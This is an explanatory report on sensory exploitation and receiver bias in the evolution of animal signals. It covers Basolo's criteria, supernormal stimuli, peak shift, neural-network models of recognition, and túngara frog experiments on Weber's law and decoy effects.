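# Sensory exploitation and receiver bias in the evolution of signals

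## What it means for a signal to exploit a receiver's bias

A courting male cockroach offers the female a secretion rich in maltose and other sugars from a gland on his back. Females at this stage are maturing eggs and eating heavily, and very small amounts of these sugars start them feeding.

Biologists call it sensory exploitation when a signal evolves because it fits a bias that its receivers already had. *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* proposes that female cockroaches' taste for sugar came from their need for food, and that the males' secretion evolved later to match it. The idea of sensory exploitation took shape between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, mainly as an explanation of courtship. Darwin had argued that female choice produced many of the ornaments and songs of male animals, and he credited females with an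 aesthetic sense, but this didn't explain where their particular tastes came from. Sensory exploitation offers one answer, that the tastes existed before the ornaments. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Endless forms of sexual selection* that the same reasoning extends to warning colours, threat displays between rivals, and flowers that attract pollinators.

A signal is a trait or act that evolved because of its effect on a receiver's behaviour. The receiver is the animal that responds, such as a possible mate, a rival, a predator or a bee looking for nectar. A cue is a feature of the world that receivers use as information but that did not evolve to influence them. For example, mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide in human breath, but breathing did not evolve to attract mosquitoes.

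One chemical can be a signal to some animals and a cue to others. Honeybees release an alarm scent as a signal to other bees. Females of the European beewolf, a wasp that hunts honeybees, use a major component of that scent as a cue to find prey. Male beewolves produce the same compound, apparently as a sex pheromone. If it evolved in males because it attracts females, it is also a signal between beewolves. *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* describes the beewolf as a possible case of sensory exploitation, which it says researchers have hardly looked for in sex pheromones.

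Some biologists define "signal" more narrowly. Some require that a signal convey information, and others that the receiver's response evolved too. The wider definition works better here, because a trait that fits a bias may convey no information, and the response it draws may have evolved for a different purpose.

A receiver bias is a tendency to respond more to some stimuli than to others, where that tendency did not evolve in response to the signal in question. Without this condition, every preference would count as a bias, and saying that a signal fits a bias would mean only that receivers like it. Lindsay and colleagues use the term more broadly, for all biased responses, including aversions, and sort them by whether they arise in the sense organs, in the brain's processing of sensory input, or in learning. A pre-existing bias is a receiver bias that was present before the signal that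 now benefits from it. If a bird's eye changed because its food changed, and the new eye happened to favour an ornament that males already had, that would be a receiver bias but not a pre-existing one.

Such biases can originate in several ways. Some, such as a taste for sugar, are useful elsewhere in the animal's life. Others may remain from a use that the species has since lost, follow incidentally from the way a nervous system is built, or arise by mutation and persist because nothing selects against them. Even a bias that evolved for courtship can qualify if it evolved for different signals and is so basic to the senses or brain that it influences which signals evolve later. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* divides biases more simply into adaptive biases, which natural selection produced, and hidden preferences, which are side effects of an organism's physiology.

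### Rival explanations of mating preferences

Biologists had other accounts of why females prefer certain males, and sensory exploitation entered the field as a competitor to them. (By convention the literature speaks of choosy females and ornamented males, though the reasoning works with the sexes reversed.)

On the direct benefits account, a female chooses a male who provides something for her or her young, such as food, a safe territory or help with care. On the good genes account, she chooses a male with a better ornament because healthier males grow better ones, and her offspring inherit genes that help them survive. Both accounts suggest that the male trait came before the female preference. The trait already varied with one of these benefits, and females who paid attention to the trait left more descendants.

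R. A. Fisher's runaway process needs no such benefit. If some females prefer long tails, and offspring inherit both tail length and the preference, those females mate with long-tailed males and their young tend to carry the genes for both. Long-tailed sons then win more matings and spread the preference along with the tail. Trait and preference evolve together, each driving the other until, as *Darwin Versus Wallace* describes, the ornament reduces survival enough to stop the process.

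On the bias account, the preference evolves before the trait. Basolo (1996), in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, treats this as the one prediction that distinguishes the account from the others. Under any of the other processes, females might happen to prefer a trait that males do not yet have, but those processes would not lead us to expect it.

Biologists have sometimes disagreed about the order in which trait and preference evolve under each rival explanation. Basolo groups good genes with Fisher's process, as accounts in which trait and preference coevolve, whereas the usual scheme puts the trait first under good genes. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because if a preference evolves soon after the trait it favours, a comparison of living species will show the two appearing together. Similarly, *Darwin Versus Wallace* points out that the genetic correlation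 between trait and preference that drives Fisher's process can also arise under direct benefits or good genes. Evidence that the two evolved together therefore does little to show why they did, and good evidence that the preference came first is much more informative.

The remaining entry on Basolo's list is what she calls correlated effects. If males prefer some trait in females and the sexes share the genes behind that preference, females may end up with the same preference as a by-product, as long as it does them little harm.

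The bias account also offers an answer to the lek paradox, a puzzle about mate choice. A lek is a gathering where males display and females visit only to mate. If females there keep choosing the same kind of male, the genes behind the winning trait should spread until every male has them. Choosing then brings no genetic benefit, and any disadvantage of being choosy should gradually eliminate the preference. A bias that is useful in another part of life can persist because its survival never depended on what females gain by choosing. Once the bias affects mating, though, its advantages and disadvantages there may also alter it.

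### Four names for overlapping ideas

Several researchers proposed versions of the bias account within about fifteen years, under different names. According to Basolo's history, George Barlow suggested in 1977 that signals should evolve towards the forms that receivers perceive best. Mary Jane West-Eberhard wrote of sensory traps in 1984, John Endler and a colleague introduced sensory drive in 1988, and Michael Ryan introduced sensory exploitation in 1990. That same year, in *Female Preference Predates the Evolution of the Sword in Swordtail Fish*, Basolo (1990) described a bias that already exists in the female's information-processing system, originates independently of sexual selection, and then selects male traits as they arise.

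The easiest way to tell the names apart is to follow a signal into the receiver. A sense organ collects the signal and turns it into nerve impulses. The brain then detects it, classifies it, assesses it and chooses a response. A bias can arise at any of these stages.

Basolo's term *pre-existing bias* is the most general name for a bias in the receiver and covers every kind. It emphasises new traits that satisfy a preference already in place. The same bias may favour quite different traits in different lineages, depending on which mutations occur.

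When Ryan first used the term *sensory exploitation*, he focused on the early stages of sensory processing, where the properties of the ear or eye make some stimuli more effective than others. He also emphasised how males modify existing traits, as when a frog's call shifts towards the pitch that the female's ear picks up best.

In a *sensory trap*, a signal looks, sounds or smells enough like something else, the model stimulus, to set off a response that evolved for the model. West-Eberhard named the idea, and John Christy developed it in his work on fiddler crabs. Male water mites, for example, set off the female's response to prey. The response can also be defensive. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* describes a group of crickets in which the male's call closely resembles the high-pitched calls of hunting bats. A female who hears it startles and shakes her legs, which moves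 the leaf under her, and the male can find her by the vibration. Recognising a bat or a food item usually takes more than a peripheral sense organ, so traps tend to involve the later stages of processing.

*Sensory drive* is broader than the other three because it includes the environment in which animals signal. Imagine a fish population that moves into murkier water. Selection adapts the eyes to the new light, since the fish must still find food and notice predators. This changes the females' preferences, and males that stand out to the altered eyes now do better. Males may also evolve to display where and when they are most visible to females and least visible to predators. That changes the light in which the whole population uses its eyes, and the cycle repeats. *An Evaluation of the Role of Sensory Drive* predicts that receivers should be most sensitive where the environment transmits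 best, and that signals should evolve to match that sensitivity. It presents sensory drive as an expansion of Ryan's model, although by Basolo's dates the term is two years older than that model.

Sensory traps and exploitation in Ryan's original sense are both kinds of pre-existing bias, and pre-existing bias is one part of the cycle of sensory drive. That part runs from the receiver's senses and brain to its preferences and then to the male's traits. The boundaries between these concepts are soft because they reflect what each author chose to stress more than differences in mechanism.

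Usage has since loosened. Rosenthal and Evans (1998), in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri*, called swordtail fish "a paradigmatic case of sexual selection by sensory exploitation", although Basolo had proposed her own term for the swordtail case. *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* includes orchids whose flowers mimic the scent of female insects, which in the older vocabulary are sensory traps and have nothing to do with the plant's choice of mate. Other authors use "sensory bias" for much the same range of cases. "Sensory exploitation" is now a common name for the whole family, including biases of higher processing, and this report uses it in that broad sense from here on.

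### Basolo's criteria

A story about a prior bias is easy to invent for almost any ornament. Basolo therefore set conditions that a case has to meet, and in their fullest form there are four:

1. The species has the trait, and females prefer it and use it in choosing mates.
2. The species' ancestors lacked the trait, or had it only in a primitive form.
3. The preference is ancestral, so that it was there before the trait.
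4. There is an identifiable bias in the senses or brain that predicts, accurately and specifically, the direction of the preference.

Researchers cannot test the mate preferences of extinct ancestors, so they test living descendants. They take a species that still lacks the ornament, as the ancestor did, and present its females with males or models that have it. If those females prefer the ornament, the preference probably goes back to an ancestor that they share with the ornamented species. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* calls the prior existence of the bias the crucial premise of the hypothesis, and describes the same test, which is whether the species of a group share the preference regardless of whether they have the signal. The inference that a preference is ancestral depends on having the family tree right.

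Requiring an identified bias guards against a circular argument. If females prefer long tails, saying that they have a bias for long tails only renames the preference. The argument would not be circular if someone measured a property of the eye or brain independently of the preference and found that it favours long tails, because that property could have been used to predict the preference before anyone tested it. In 1996 Basolo required this only for claims that a bias was specifically sensory, and she knew of one case that met all four conditions, that of the túngara frog and a close relative. In later versions of the list, the requirement applies to any pre-existing bias.

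She was also wary of calling a bias sensory too readily. When males seem to exploit how females detect prey, the females may be responding to a search image (a learned or inherited picture of what food is like), which would involve more of the brain than a few neurons in the sense organ. A bias can be real even if no one has located it, and there can be strong evidence that a preference came before the signal even when its basis is unknown.

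### What "exploit" implies

In biology, "exploit" does not imply, as it does in everyday speech, that the exploiter acts knowingly or at the other's expense. A male cockroach need not know what females like to eat. Males differ in what their glands secrete, those whose secretion happens to taste good to females mate more often, and their sons inherit the trait. This process requires no plan, or even a brain, as the orchids show.

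A signal that exploits a receiver's bias may or may not harm the receiver. The female cockroach gets sugar. A female who can quickly find and recognise a mate spends less time exposed to predators and has more time to feed, so a signal that fits her senses well may benefit her even if it reveals nothing about the male's quality. In *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication*, Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) report a signal that began as a trap and became reliable, with no change in how receivers respond to the model stimulus outside mating. A male insect that courts an orchid, however, wastes his effort. Lindsay and colleagues allow that a bias may be adaptive, neutral, or even harmful in the setting where a signal exploits it, as long as its benefits elsewhere make up for the harm.

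The account also explains only how a signal begins to spread, and other processes may shape its later history. Basolo describes a pre-existing bias as creating an "adaptive field" for a trait that does not yet exist. Most new mutations are rare, and many vanish by chance before selection can act on them. A mutation that produces a trait females already favour is more likely to persist because it brings extra matings from the start. Later, if males in better condition grow larger versions of the ornament, females who choose large ones may gain good genes, which strengthens the preference. Fisher's process can begin as soon as preference and trait vary together. Natural selection may also alter the bias itself because it affects feeding or safety, and this would change how females respond to the ornament.

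The accounts that began as competitors can therefore all be true of one ornament, at different times or at once. They also explain different things. The good-genes hypothesis can explain why a male should be as bright as his condition allows, but it explains little about why he is blue and green. Explaining those colors requires looking at the light he displays in and the eyes that see him.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a signal's elaboration receiver bias can explain on its own. Lindsay and colleagues argue that bias is enough both to start a signal and to exaggerate it, with no genetic correlation between trait and preference. They suggest treating it as the null model of signal evolution, the default that researchers must rule out before claiming more. Its simplicity is a fair argument for doing so. But even if bias could have been enough in principle, other processes may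 have contributed in a given species. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* says that biologists have paid less attention to whether sexual selection later strengthens or weakens a preference than to where the preference came from. Showing that females had a preference before males had the ornament does not settle that question.

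## How learning and recognition produce preferences for things never met

If a preference existed before an ornament, something other than the ornament must have produced the preference. The five possible sources are a function that the species has lost, the incidental wiring of the nervous system, a use outside courtship, a very basic use in earlier courtship, and a mutation that nothing selected against. A preference can have more than one source.

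Recognition and learning can produce receiver biases as by-products. An animal recognises food, parents and mates with a rule that evolution or learning built from a limited set of examples. The rule also produces responses to things outside that set. Selection has had no chance to correct those responses, because the animal's ancestors never met those things. The resulting preferences stay hidden until the right stimulus appears.

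### Supernormal stimuli

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill. Around 1950 the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen held model gull heads in front of chicks to find out which features made them peck. He and his colleague A. C. Perdeck found that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a normal parental bill. Biologists call an exaggerated or artificial stimulus supernormal when it draws a stronger response than the natural one.

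Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembles the parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it while crouching in the nest. Later experiments gave that idea little support. In those experiments, chicks chose food that was red, thin or striped like the rod, which is some evidence that their response to the rod reflects what they like to eat, but other explanations remain possible.

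Tinbergen corrected his data on the colour of the patch and at first said so. According to a news report reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the finding without mentioning the correction. Carel ten Cate of Leiden University analysed the series of publications and told the reporter that many small changes had made the result look simpler than it was. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) also repeated the experiment with chicks and published the results as *Tinbergen revisited*.

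Other experiments support the idea that a few features of the bill control pecking. Herring gull chicks given a choice between red and green lights of various intensities chose red in 49 of 64 tests. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that the size of the spot strongly affected begging even within the natural range of sizes. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that chicks of this related species almost never pecked at a normal head without a bill, but pecked at a bill on an irregularly shaped head about as often as at the standard model.

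A chick that responds to a few features will respond to anything that has them, and more strongly if the features are exaggerated. A gull also has to catch fish with its bill, so the bill won't necessarily evolve into a striped rod. A supernormal response shows which changes a receiver would favour, but whether those changes spread also depends on their disadvantages to the sender.

### Peak shift

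Animals can also acquire such responses by learning. In experiments from the 1950s described by Kamo (2000) in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, pigeons that got food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres also pecked at lights of similar colour. Psychologists call this generalisation. A graph of pecking against wavelength, called a response gradient, peaks at the rewarded colour. In 1937 Kenneth Spence proposed that a stimulus that brings no reward produces a similar gradient of inhibition, and that an animal's behaviour reflects the difference between the two.

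Imagine that an animal gets a reward when a stimulus has the value 5 and none when it has the value 3. The stimulus could be anything that varies in one dimension, such as the length of a tail. Let the reward produce a response gradient of height 1 and the non-reward an inhibitory gradient of height 0.6, both with a width (standard deviation) of 2. At any value x, the net response is then

exp(−(x − 5)²/8) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 3)²/8)

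| Stimulus value | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (never rewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The net response peaks near 5.7, a value that was never rewarded. The excitation curve is level at its top, so a small step above 5 loses very little excitation, but the inhibition curve is falling steeply there, so the same step removes a good deal of inhibition. The net response keeps rising until about 5.7, after which excitation falls faster than inhibition. Psychologists call this peak shift, and the peak always moves away from the unrewarded value. The size of the shift depends on how much the two curves overlap. If the unrewarded value were 0 instead of 3, the peak would move only to about 5.1.

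Lindsay and colleagues distinguish peak shift from area shift, in which the animal still responds most to the rewarded value but responds more to values on one side of it than on the other. They call a preference open-ended if it does not weaken anywhere in the range considered. Peak shift and open-ended preferences would favour exaggeration, because a male with a somewhat longer tail than the males females learned from would attract more females than those males do. Area shift would not, because he would attract fewer females than those males, though still more than a male whose tail is shorter than theirs by the same amount.

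Daniel Weary, Tim Guilford and Ronald Weisman applied peak shift to mate choice in 1993. They proposed that females that learn to tell suitable mates from unsuitable ones may come to prefer males more elaborate than any they learned from. Suppose young females learn to approach males, whose tails are about 5 units long, and to ignore other females, whose tails are about 3. They should then respond most to a male with a tail of 5.7, if one appears. This preference can arise even if choosing him brings no extra benefit, because the females gained from learning to tell the sexes apart.

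One round of peak shift would lengthen tails only a little. But if each generation of females learns from the males around it, the rewarded length rises as tails lengthen, and the peak rises with it. In the example above, the second step would be smaller than the first, because males' tails would be further from the length that females learned to ignore. Kamo simulated a related process and found that signals became more exaggerated when receivers learned to recognize them afresh in each generation than when they inherited that recognition.

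### Can a simple network have a taste for long tails?

Peak shift concerns one feature that varies along one scale, but a female looking at a male sees many features at once. In the 1990s several biologists used artificial neural networks to model how she might recognise him. Input cells respond to parts of an image and pass their activity to a layer of hidden cells, which pass theirs to an output cell that accepts or rejects the image. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one cell excites or inhibits the next, and training adjusts these weights.

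Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, argued that recognition mechanisms have "inevitable biases in response" that might be enough to explain exaggerated male traits. They modelled recognition with simple neural networks, each with a six-by-six grid of input cells, ten hidden cells and one output cell. They trained the networks to accept a crude picture of a bird with a tail two squares long, which stood for a male of the right species, and to reject random patterns and a bird with a tail one square long. The training imitated natural selection by copying the more successful networks with small random changes to their weights. When tested on new pictures, the networks responded more strongly to a longer tail than to the one they had evolved to accept.

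Kamo and two colleagues rebuilt the network and got a different result. They kept a population of 20 networks and showed each one 150 images per generation: 50 of the right species, 50 of the wrong one and 50 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting the right species and lost a point for accepting anything else. The ten best left two copies each, with mutations. After 10,000 generations the networks accepted the right species 98.1% of the time and the wrong species 2.6% of the time. They often accepted a three-square tail, but less often than the two-square tail. Acceptance also peaked at two squares in tests with fractional lengths between one and three. In Lindsay and colleagues' terms, this looks like an area shift without a peak shift.

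The results depended on how the networks were trained. When Kamo used new random patterns in each generation instead of a fixed set of 20, the networks learned less well and still accepted the wrong species about 20% of the time. When the random patterns contained only two black squares each, the networks accepted a bird with longer wings nearly as often as the right species. Kamo concluded that Enquist and Arak's result was "completely wrong" and suspected that they had stopped training too early or selected too weakly.

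That conclusion is too strong. Enquist and Arak did not describe their training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it exactly, so the new result shows only that a preference for longer tails is not inevitable. Kamo claims that the preference should not appear after long and careful training. Real animals often have to learn from few examples, and a partly trained network may be a fair model of some of them. Whether a particular species shows a peak shift has to be tested in that species.

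### Symmetry as a by-product

Many animals and flowers are symmetrical, and females of some species prefer symmetrical males. One explanation is that a male must be healthy to grow both sides alike. In 1994 Enquist and Arak, and separately Rufus Johnstone, proposed that a preference for symmetry could be a by-product of recognition. Johnstone's neural networks were selected to recognise mates, and they came to prefer symmetrical males. This is plausible because errors in growth lengthen the left side as often as the right, so the average male is symmetrical even if most individual males are not. A receiver tuned to the average will favour symmetry.

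Enquist and Arak argued that an animal has to recognise an object whichever way up it is, and that a symmetrical pattern changes less when turned. Bullock and Cliff (1996) describe the model in detail in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*. The receiver was a network with a seven-by-seven grid of input cells, with separate receptors for red, green and blue, 15 hidden cells and an output cell. The signal was a five-by-five pattern of coloured squares. The network had to accept the signal and reject other patterns, wherever they fell on the grid and in several orientations. Signal and network evolved in turn through small random changes, which were kept if they improved recognition. Both started at random, and the signals became brightly coloured and markedly symmetrical.

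Bullock and Cliff repeated this and also got symmetrical signals. But the model rotated patterns only by quarter turns, whereas a real animal may see an object at any angle. When they used 16 orientations instead of four, the signals became plain blocks of a single bold colour, even if they had started out symmetrical. A plain block looks much the same at any angle. The networks had been selecting for signals that look the same however they are turned, and with only four orientations, four-way symmetry was enough. Bullock and Cliff traced the bright colours partly to how the model handled mutations, which tended to push colours towards their extreme values.

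Bullock and Cliff concluded that this bias cannot explain the complex symmetrical patterns of real animals. But their version was artificial in a different way, because the networks had to tell the signal from only three other patterns: one white, one black and one random. In a forest full of coloured objects, a plain green block would not be very distinctive, so a recognisable signal might need more structure. Neither version shows which patterns a bird would favour.

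### How much a simple model can show

In 1995, Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected to using networks with so few cells to demonstrate general principles of perception, because such networks may not behave like real recognition systems in the ways that matter. They argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals might not be a true parallel to peak shift or supernormal stimuli, and that their preference for symmetry might be an artefact of how the modellers had set them up. They did not object to more sophisticated networks that reproduce known properties of real visual systems.

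Defenders of the simple models replied that even the simplest network can come to prefer a trait entirely unlike the ones it evolved to recognise, and that a larger network with more connections should have more unexpected preferences. They added that two populations evolving to recognise the same target may encode it differently and so end up with different hidden preferences. This could lead the males of the two populations to evolve different signals even in the same environment.

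The reply defends well the claim that hidden preferences exist, but it does little to support claims about which traits they favour. Enquist and Arak had made such claims about long tails and symmetry, and those were the results that changed when other researchers altered the training. If the same target can produce different hidden preferences, a modeller has even less reason to expect a particular one in a real species.

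In a model of hearing, Kamo and Yoh Iwasa found a hidden preference that appeared much more regularly. Some pairs of notes, called consonances, sound more pleasant together than others. Natural sounds such as a voice contain a basic tone and a series of higher tones, or harmonics, whose spacing matches many of the consonances. The researchers trained networks to accept single tones with their harmonics and to reject noise, as an infant might learn its mother's voice, and then tested them on pairs of pure notes. In 46 of 50 networks, the average response was stronger to consonances than to dissonances. When they instead trained a network to favour one consonance over one dissonance, it did not extend the preference to other pairs. The difference suggests that a hidden preference depends on what the new stimulus shares with the old ones, and researchers can sometimes measure this overlap in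 advance.

### Deeper networks

Later networks are much closer to the sophisticated models that Dawkins and Guilford had in mind. A convolutional network analyses an image through layers that detect local features, and its activity resembles that of the mammalian visual cortex. In the preprint *Sensory cheating*, Laan and de Polavieja (2018) used one to study contests in which two animals judge each other's size and the smaller one retreats.

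Laan and de Polavieja placed a model bird in 40,000 small natural scenes, varying its height, angle, position and surface texture, and trained a network with four convolutional layers to estimate its size. They then kept the network fixed and altered the bird in small steps, changing each pixel of its body in the direction that most increased the estimated size, averaged over many backgrounds and positions. The bird's edges grew more pronounced, its centre darker and its colours stranger, and the network estimated it to be considerably larger than it was. The patterns also made four other separately trained networks overestimate the bird's size, but not an incompletely trained one. In further tests, they produced patterns that made a bird look larger at every viewing distance.

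They suggest that unusual colours work because the network had learned to judge size only in ordinary scenes, so its training had not corrected its estimates for colours it never saw. They add that bright colours in guppies might have a similar effect on the fish's brain, but this is speculation. Bullock and Cliff's warning also applies, since the experimenters chose the scenes and calculated the best change at each step, whereas evolution depends on mutations arising. The network also could not evolve resistance.

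The deception made small, medium and large birds all look bigger, but their order by size stayed the same, perhaps because a larger bird has more surface to decorate. The network's judgements were therefore still useful for settling contests, since a rival that retreated from the bird that looked larger would be retreating from the one that was larger.

### Whether a bias carries over from food to mates

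In all of these models, the researchers tested recognition of the same general kind of thing, such as birds or sounds. But biologists often suppose that sensory bias carries over from one activity to another, so that selection for finding red food also makes females prefer red males. This assumes that the two preferences share genes because they share a sensory system. Fuller (2009) examined this assumption in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* by simulating selection on populations of neural networks.

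Fuller first selected networks in her simulations for preferences in both feeding and mating. Preferences for red food and red mates evolved no more easily than preferences for red food and blue mates, as they should have if a shared sensory system tied feeding and mating together. When she selected on feeding alone, networks selected for a food colour became more attracted to mates of a similar colour, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Fuller concluded that selection on feeding may influence females' initial mating preference, but did not constrain how the two preferences evolved together in her simulations.

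Such a preference may stay weak for a long time if only its effect on mating can strengthen it. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* models females who already prefer conspicuous males and adds a gene that strengthens this preference. Choosing more strongly neither directly harms nor benefits the female, so the gene can spread only through its association with the genes of successful males. In a single population, the gene's frequency rose by at most a quarter of a percentage point in 10,000 generations. Among the habitat arrangements tested, preference strength evolved only when two populations lived in places that favoured different males and exchanged few migrants.

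## How signals are shaped by detection, comparison and memory

The biases in those models favoured particular things, such as red food or a long tail. Receivers also have limits that affect signals of every kind. A female frog can't choose a male she doesn't hear, prefer one of two calls that sound the same to her, or go back to a male she has forgotten.

Tim Guilford and Marian Stamp Dawkins introduced the name "receiver psychology" in *Receiver psychology and the evolution of animal signals* (1991). It refers to how receivers detect, discriminate, compare and remember signals, and how this shapes signal design. It concerns a signal's efficacy more than its content. The content is what a receiver can learn from the signal, for example that an insect is poisonous. The efficacy is how well the signal gets through and produces a response. A dull brown could indicate poison reliably if only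 poisonous insects had that exact shade, but birds might overlook it, confuse it with other browns or forget what it meant.

Theories about honest signals, such as the good genes account, mostly address what signals convey. In *Receiver psychology and the design of animal signals* (1993), Guilford and Dawkins argued that evolutionary biologists should pay more attention to how receivers' senses and brains constrain the form of signals.

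### Detection, discrimination and memory

A signal is detectable if receivers can easily perceive it as distinct from its background. Rowe (1999), in *Receiver psychology and the evolution of multicomponent signals*, describes a 1958 experiment in which people listened for a sound so faint that they heard it only a little more than half the time. When a flash of light accompanied the sound, their chance of hearing it rose by about 30%. The flash helped most when it came one to three seconds before the sound, probably because it alerted the listeners. Many animal displays begin with a movement that may alert receivers in the same way. Rowe predicts that the start of a display will often carry less information than what follows.

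Discrimination means telling one signal from another, and it can require a much clearer signal than detection does. Male túngara frogs call with a whine and may add up to seven short notes called chucks. Karin Akre and Michael Ryan found in 2010 that females preferred calls with several chucks to plain whines once the sound reached about 72 decibels, but preferred three chucks to one only once it reached about 90. Sound in open air loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the 18-decibel difference means a female would have to be about eight times closer to show the second preference.

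Animals learn to tell two options apart more easily when the options differ in more than one way. In 1952 a psychologist trained rats to choose between the arms of a Y-shaped maze. For some rats the arms differed in colour, for some in sound, and for others in both. The rats with both differences learned the task in fewer trials than either of the other groups.

Memory is especially important for warning colours. A bird that eats a foul-tasting insect has to connect the taste with the insect's appearance and recognise the next one before attacking it. A bright pattern makes the insect easier to find, so it benefits the insect only if birds learn quickly enough to make up for the extra attacks. Visual contrast appears to help birds learn. According to *When less is more* (MacGillavry, Spezie and Fusani, 2023), most experiments on contrast and memory in animals have used warning-coloured prey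 or other foods that animals learn to avoid.

Guilford and Dawkins treated memorability as a matter of learning. Rowe points out that psychologists distinguish learning, which forms an association, from memory, which maintains it, and that most of the relevant evidence is about learning. In one of her examples, researchers played recorded songs to hand-reared male nightingales and pulsed a strobe light in time with some of the songs. The birds learned and repeated more of the songs accompanied by the light, although the light was unrelated to nightingale song.

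### Why displays combine sights, sounds and smells

Many displays have several parts, such as a call and a dance, or a colour and a smell. Each part might carry different information, but a second part can also make a signal more effective without adding any information.

The simplest reason a two-part signal is easier to detect is that the receiver has two chances to notice it. If a female has a 50% chance of noticing a male's call and an independent 50% chance of noticing his movement, she misses both 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and notices at least one 75% of the time. Having two parts can also speed up her response, because she can respond to whichever part she notices first.

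People often do better than this calculation predicts when the parts reach different senses. They respond to a light and a sound together faster than they would if they were responding to whichever one they noticed first. Even a sound they don't need to respond to speeds up their reaction to a light, and the sound can come up to 120 milliseconds after the light. Psychologists call this intersensory facilitation.

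Two parts of a signal that reach the same sense are less reliably useful. When macaques had to tell apart objects that differed in both colour and shape, they relied on colour alone. In other experiments, animals that had learned about a light and a tone separately responded more strongly to the two together, but animals that had learned about a click and a tone did not. Later work found benefits within a single sense too, so the benefit may depend on how different the parts are. An additional part may also add nothing if the other is much more intense. Parts that call for different responses can make receivers slower and less accurate, so Rowe doubts that animals often send different messages at the same time.

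A part of a signal can be useful even if receivers don't base their choices on it. Male guppies have black markings around their orange patches that make the orange stand out, but females do not choose males for the black itself. An experimenter who tested only the black markings might conclude that they have no effect on mate choice.

Rowe's evidence comes largely from people and laboratory animals responding to lights and tones, so applying it to courtship relies partly on analogy. She also leaves open whether receivers could already combine their senses before signals with several parts evolved. Rattlesnakes combine vision with infrared detection, and pigeons combine vision with a magnetic sense, though neither species uses infrared or magnetism to communicate. This suggests that animals combined their senses to perceive the world better, and that signals later evolved to suit this ability.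 But receivers also respond specially to certain combinations, such as a warning colour with a warning odour, and these responses may have evolved along with the signals. Rowe thinks both processes probably contributed.

### Weber's law and the limits of exaggeration

Weber's law states that how noticeable a difference is depends on its size relative to the original stimulus. If I is the size of a stimulus and ΔI is the smallest change that a receiver notices, then ΔI/I is roughly constant. For example, adding a second chuck to a frog's one-chuck call is an increase of 100%. Although each added chuck is the same sound, a third adds 50%, a fourth 33% and a fifth 25%.

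Akre, Ryan and their colleagues tested whether this law describes how female túngara frogs and frog-eating bats compare calls. The bats find the frogs by their calls, so a call that attracts a mate can also attract a predator. Both frogs and bats preferred more elaborate calls, but both became less selective as the number of chucks rose, because they responded to the ratio between the numbers of chucks in the calls. Herp News' *Frogs’ Songs Attract Females, and Predators* (2011) reported that many females in the Panama study seemed to prefer two chucks to one, but most showed no preference between three and two.

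These results suggest that most females need a ratio between 1.5 and 2 before they show a preference. If they need a ratio of 2, a male would need two chucks to stand out from a rival with one, but six to stand out from a rival with three. The difference he needs grows from one chuck to three.

*Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (UT Austin, 2011) explains the result as a loss of the ability to detect differences. A choice test can't quite show that, because a female might hear a difference and not act on it. *Categorical perception of a natural, multivariate signal* (Baugh, Akre and Ryan, 2008) separates discriminating between stimuli from labelling them, or treating those on either side of a boundary as different kinds of thing. A female who labelled both two and three chucks as "good enough" would show no preference even if she could hear the difference.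 The bats' preferences weakened in the same way, even though bats want a meal rather than a mate, which makes the labelling explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Each additional chuck adds less danger as well as less appeal, because the bats also respond to ratios. The females' growing indifference therefore seems to limit calls more than the bats do, although biologists often suppose that predators stop ornaments from becoming more extreme. Weber's law does not set a maximum by itself, however. Calls could keep getting longer unless females ignore differences below some size, or each chuck has a drawback, such as effort, that does not shrink as the call grows.

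Peak shift can make receivers favour exaggerated versions of traits they know, but if they compare traits by proportion, each further increase of the same absolute size benefits the sender less. Growing by a tenth adds one centimetre to a ten-centimetre tail and five centimetres to a fifty-centimetre tail, and the longer tail may be much harder to carry.

### Can a bad option change a frog's mind?

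Weber's law describes a comparison between two calls, but a female frog at a pond usually hears a chorus. Models of mate choice commonly assume that her preference between two males stays the same when a third joins in, a property economists call regularity. People often violate it, and sellers sometimes take advantage by adding a decoy, a poor option that makes a similar but better one more attractive.

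Lea and Ryan (2015), in *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs*, tested regularity with three artificial calls. According to Science News' *Decoy switches frogs’ mating call preference*, the most attractive call repeated fastest (B), another was intermediate in tone and speed (A), and the decoy was low but slow (C). The researchers released females in a room with loudspeakers and recorded which speaker each female approached. In one version of the experiment all the speakers were on the floor. In another, the decoy came from the ceiling, where a frog could hear it but not reach it. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, gives the proportions from the published data:

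| Calls played | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Females tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 37% | 63% | not played | 118 |
| All three, with C on the floor | 55% | 28% | 17% | 40 |
| All three, with C on the ceiling | 61% | 39% | out of reach | 79 |
| A against C | 84% | not played | 16% | 90 |
| B against C | not played | 69% | 31% | 90 |

When females heard the calls two at a time, they consistently ranked B above A and A above C. Adding C to the choice between A and B raised A's share from 37% to 55%, even though some females chose C. Playing C from the ceiling, where females could not reach it, produced much the same change, so the effect did not depend on the decoy being an available mate.

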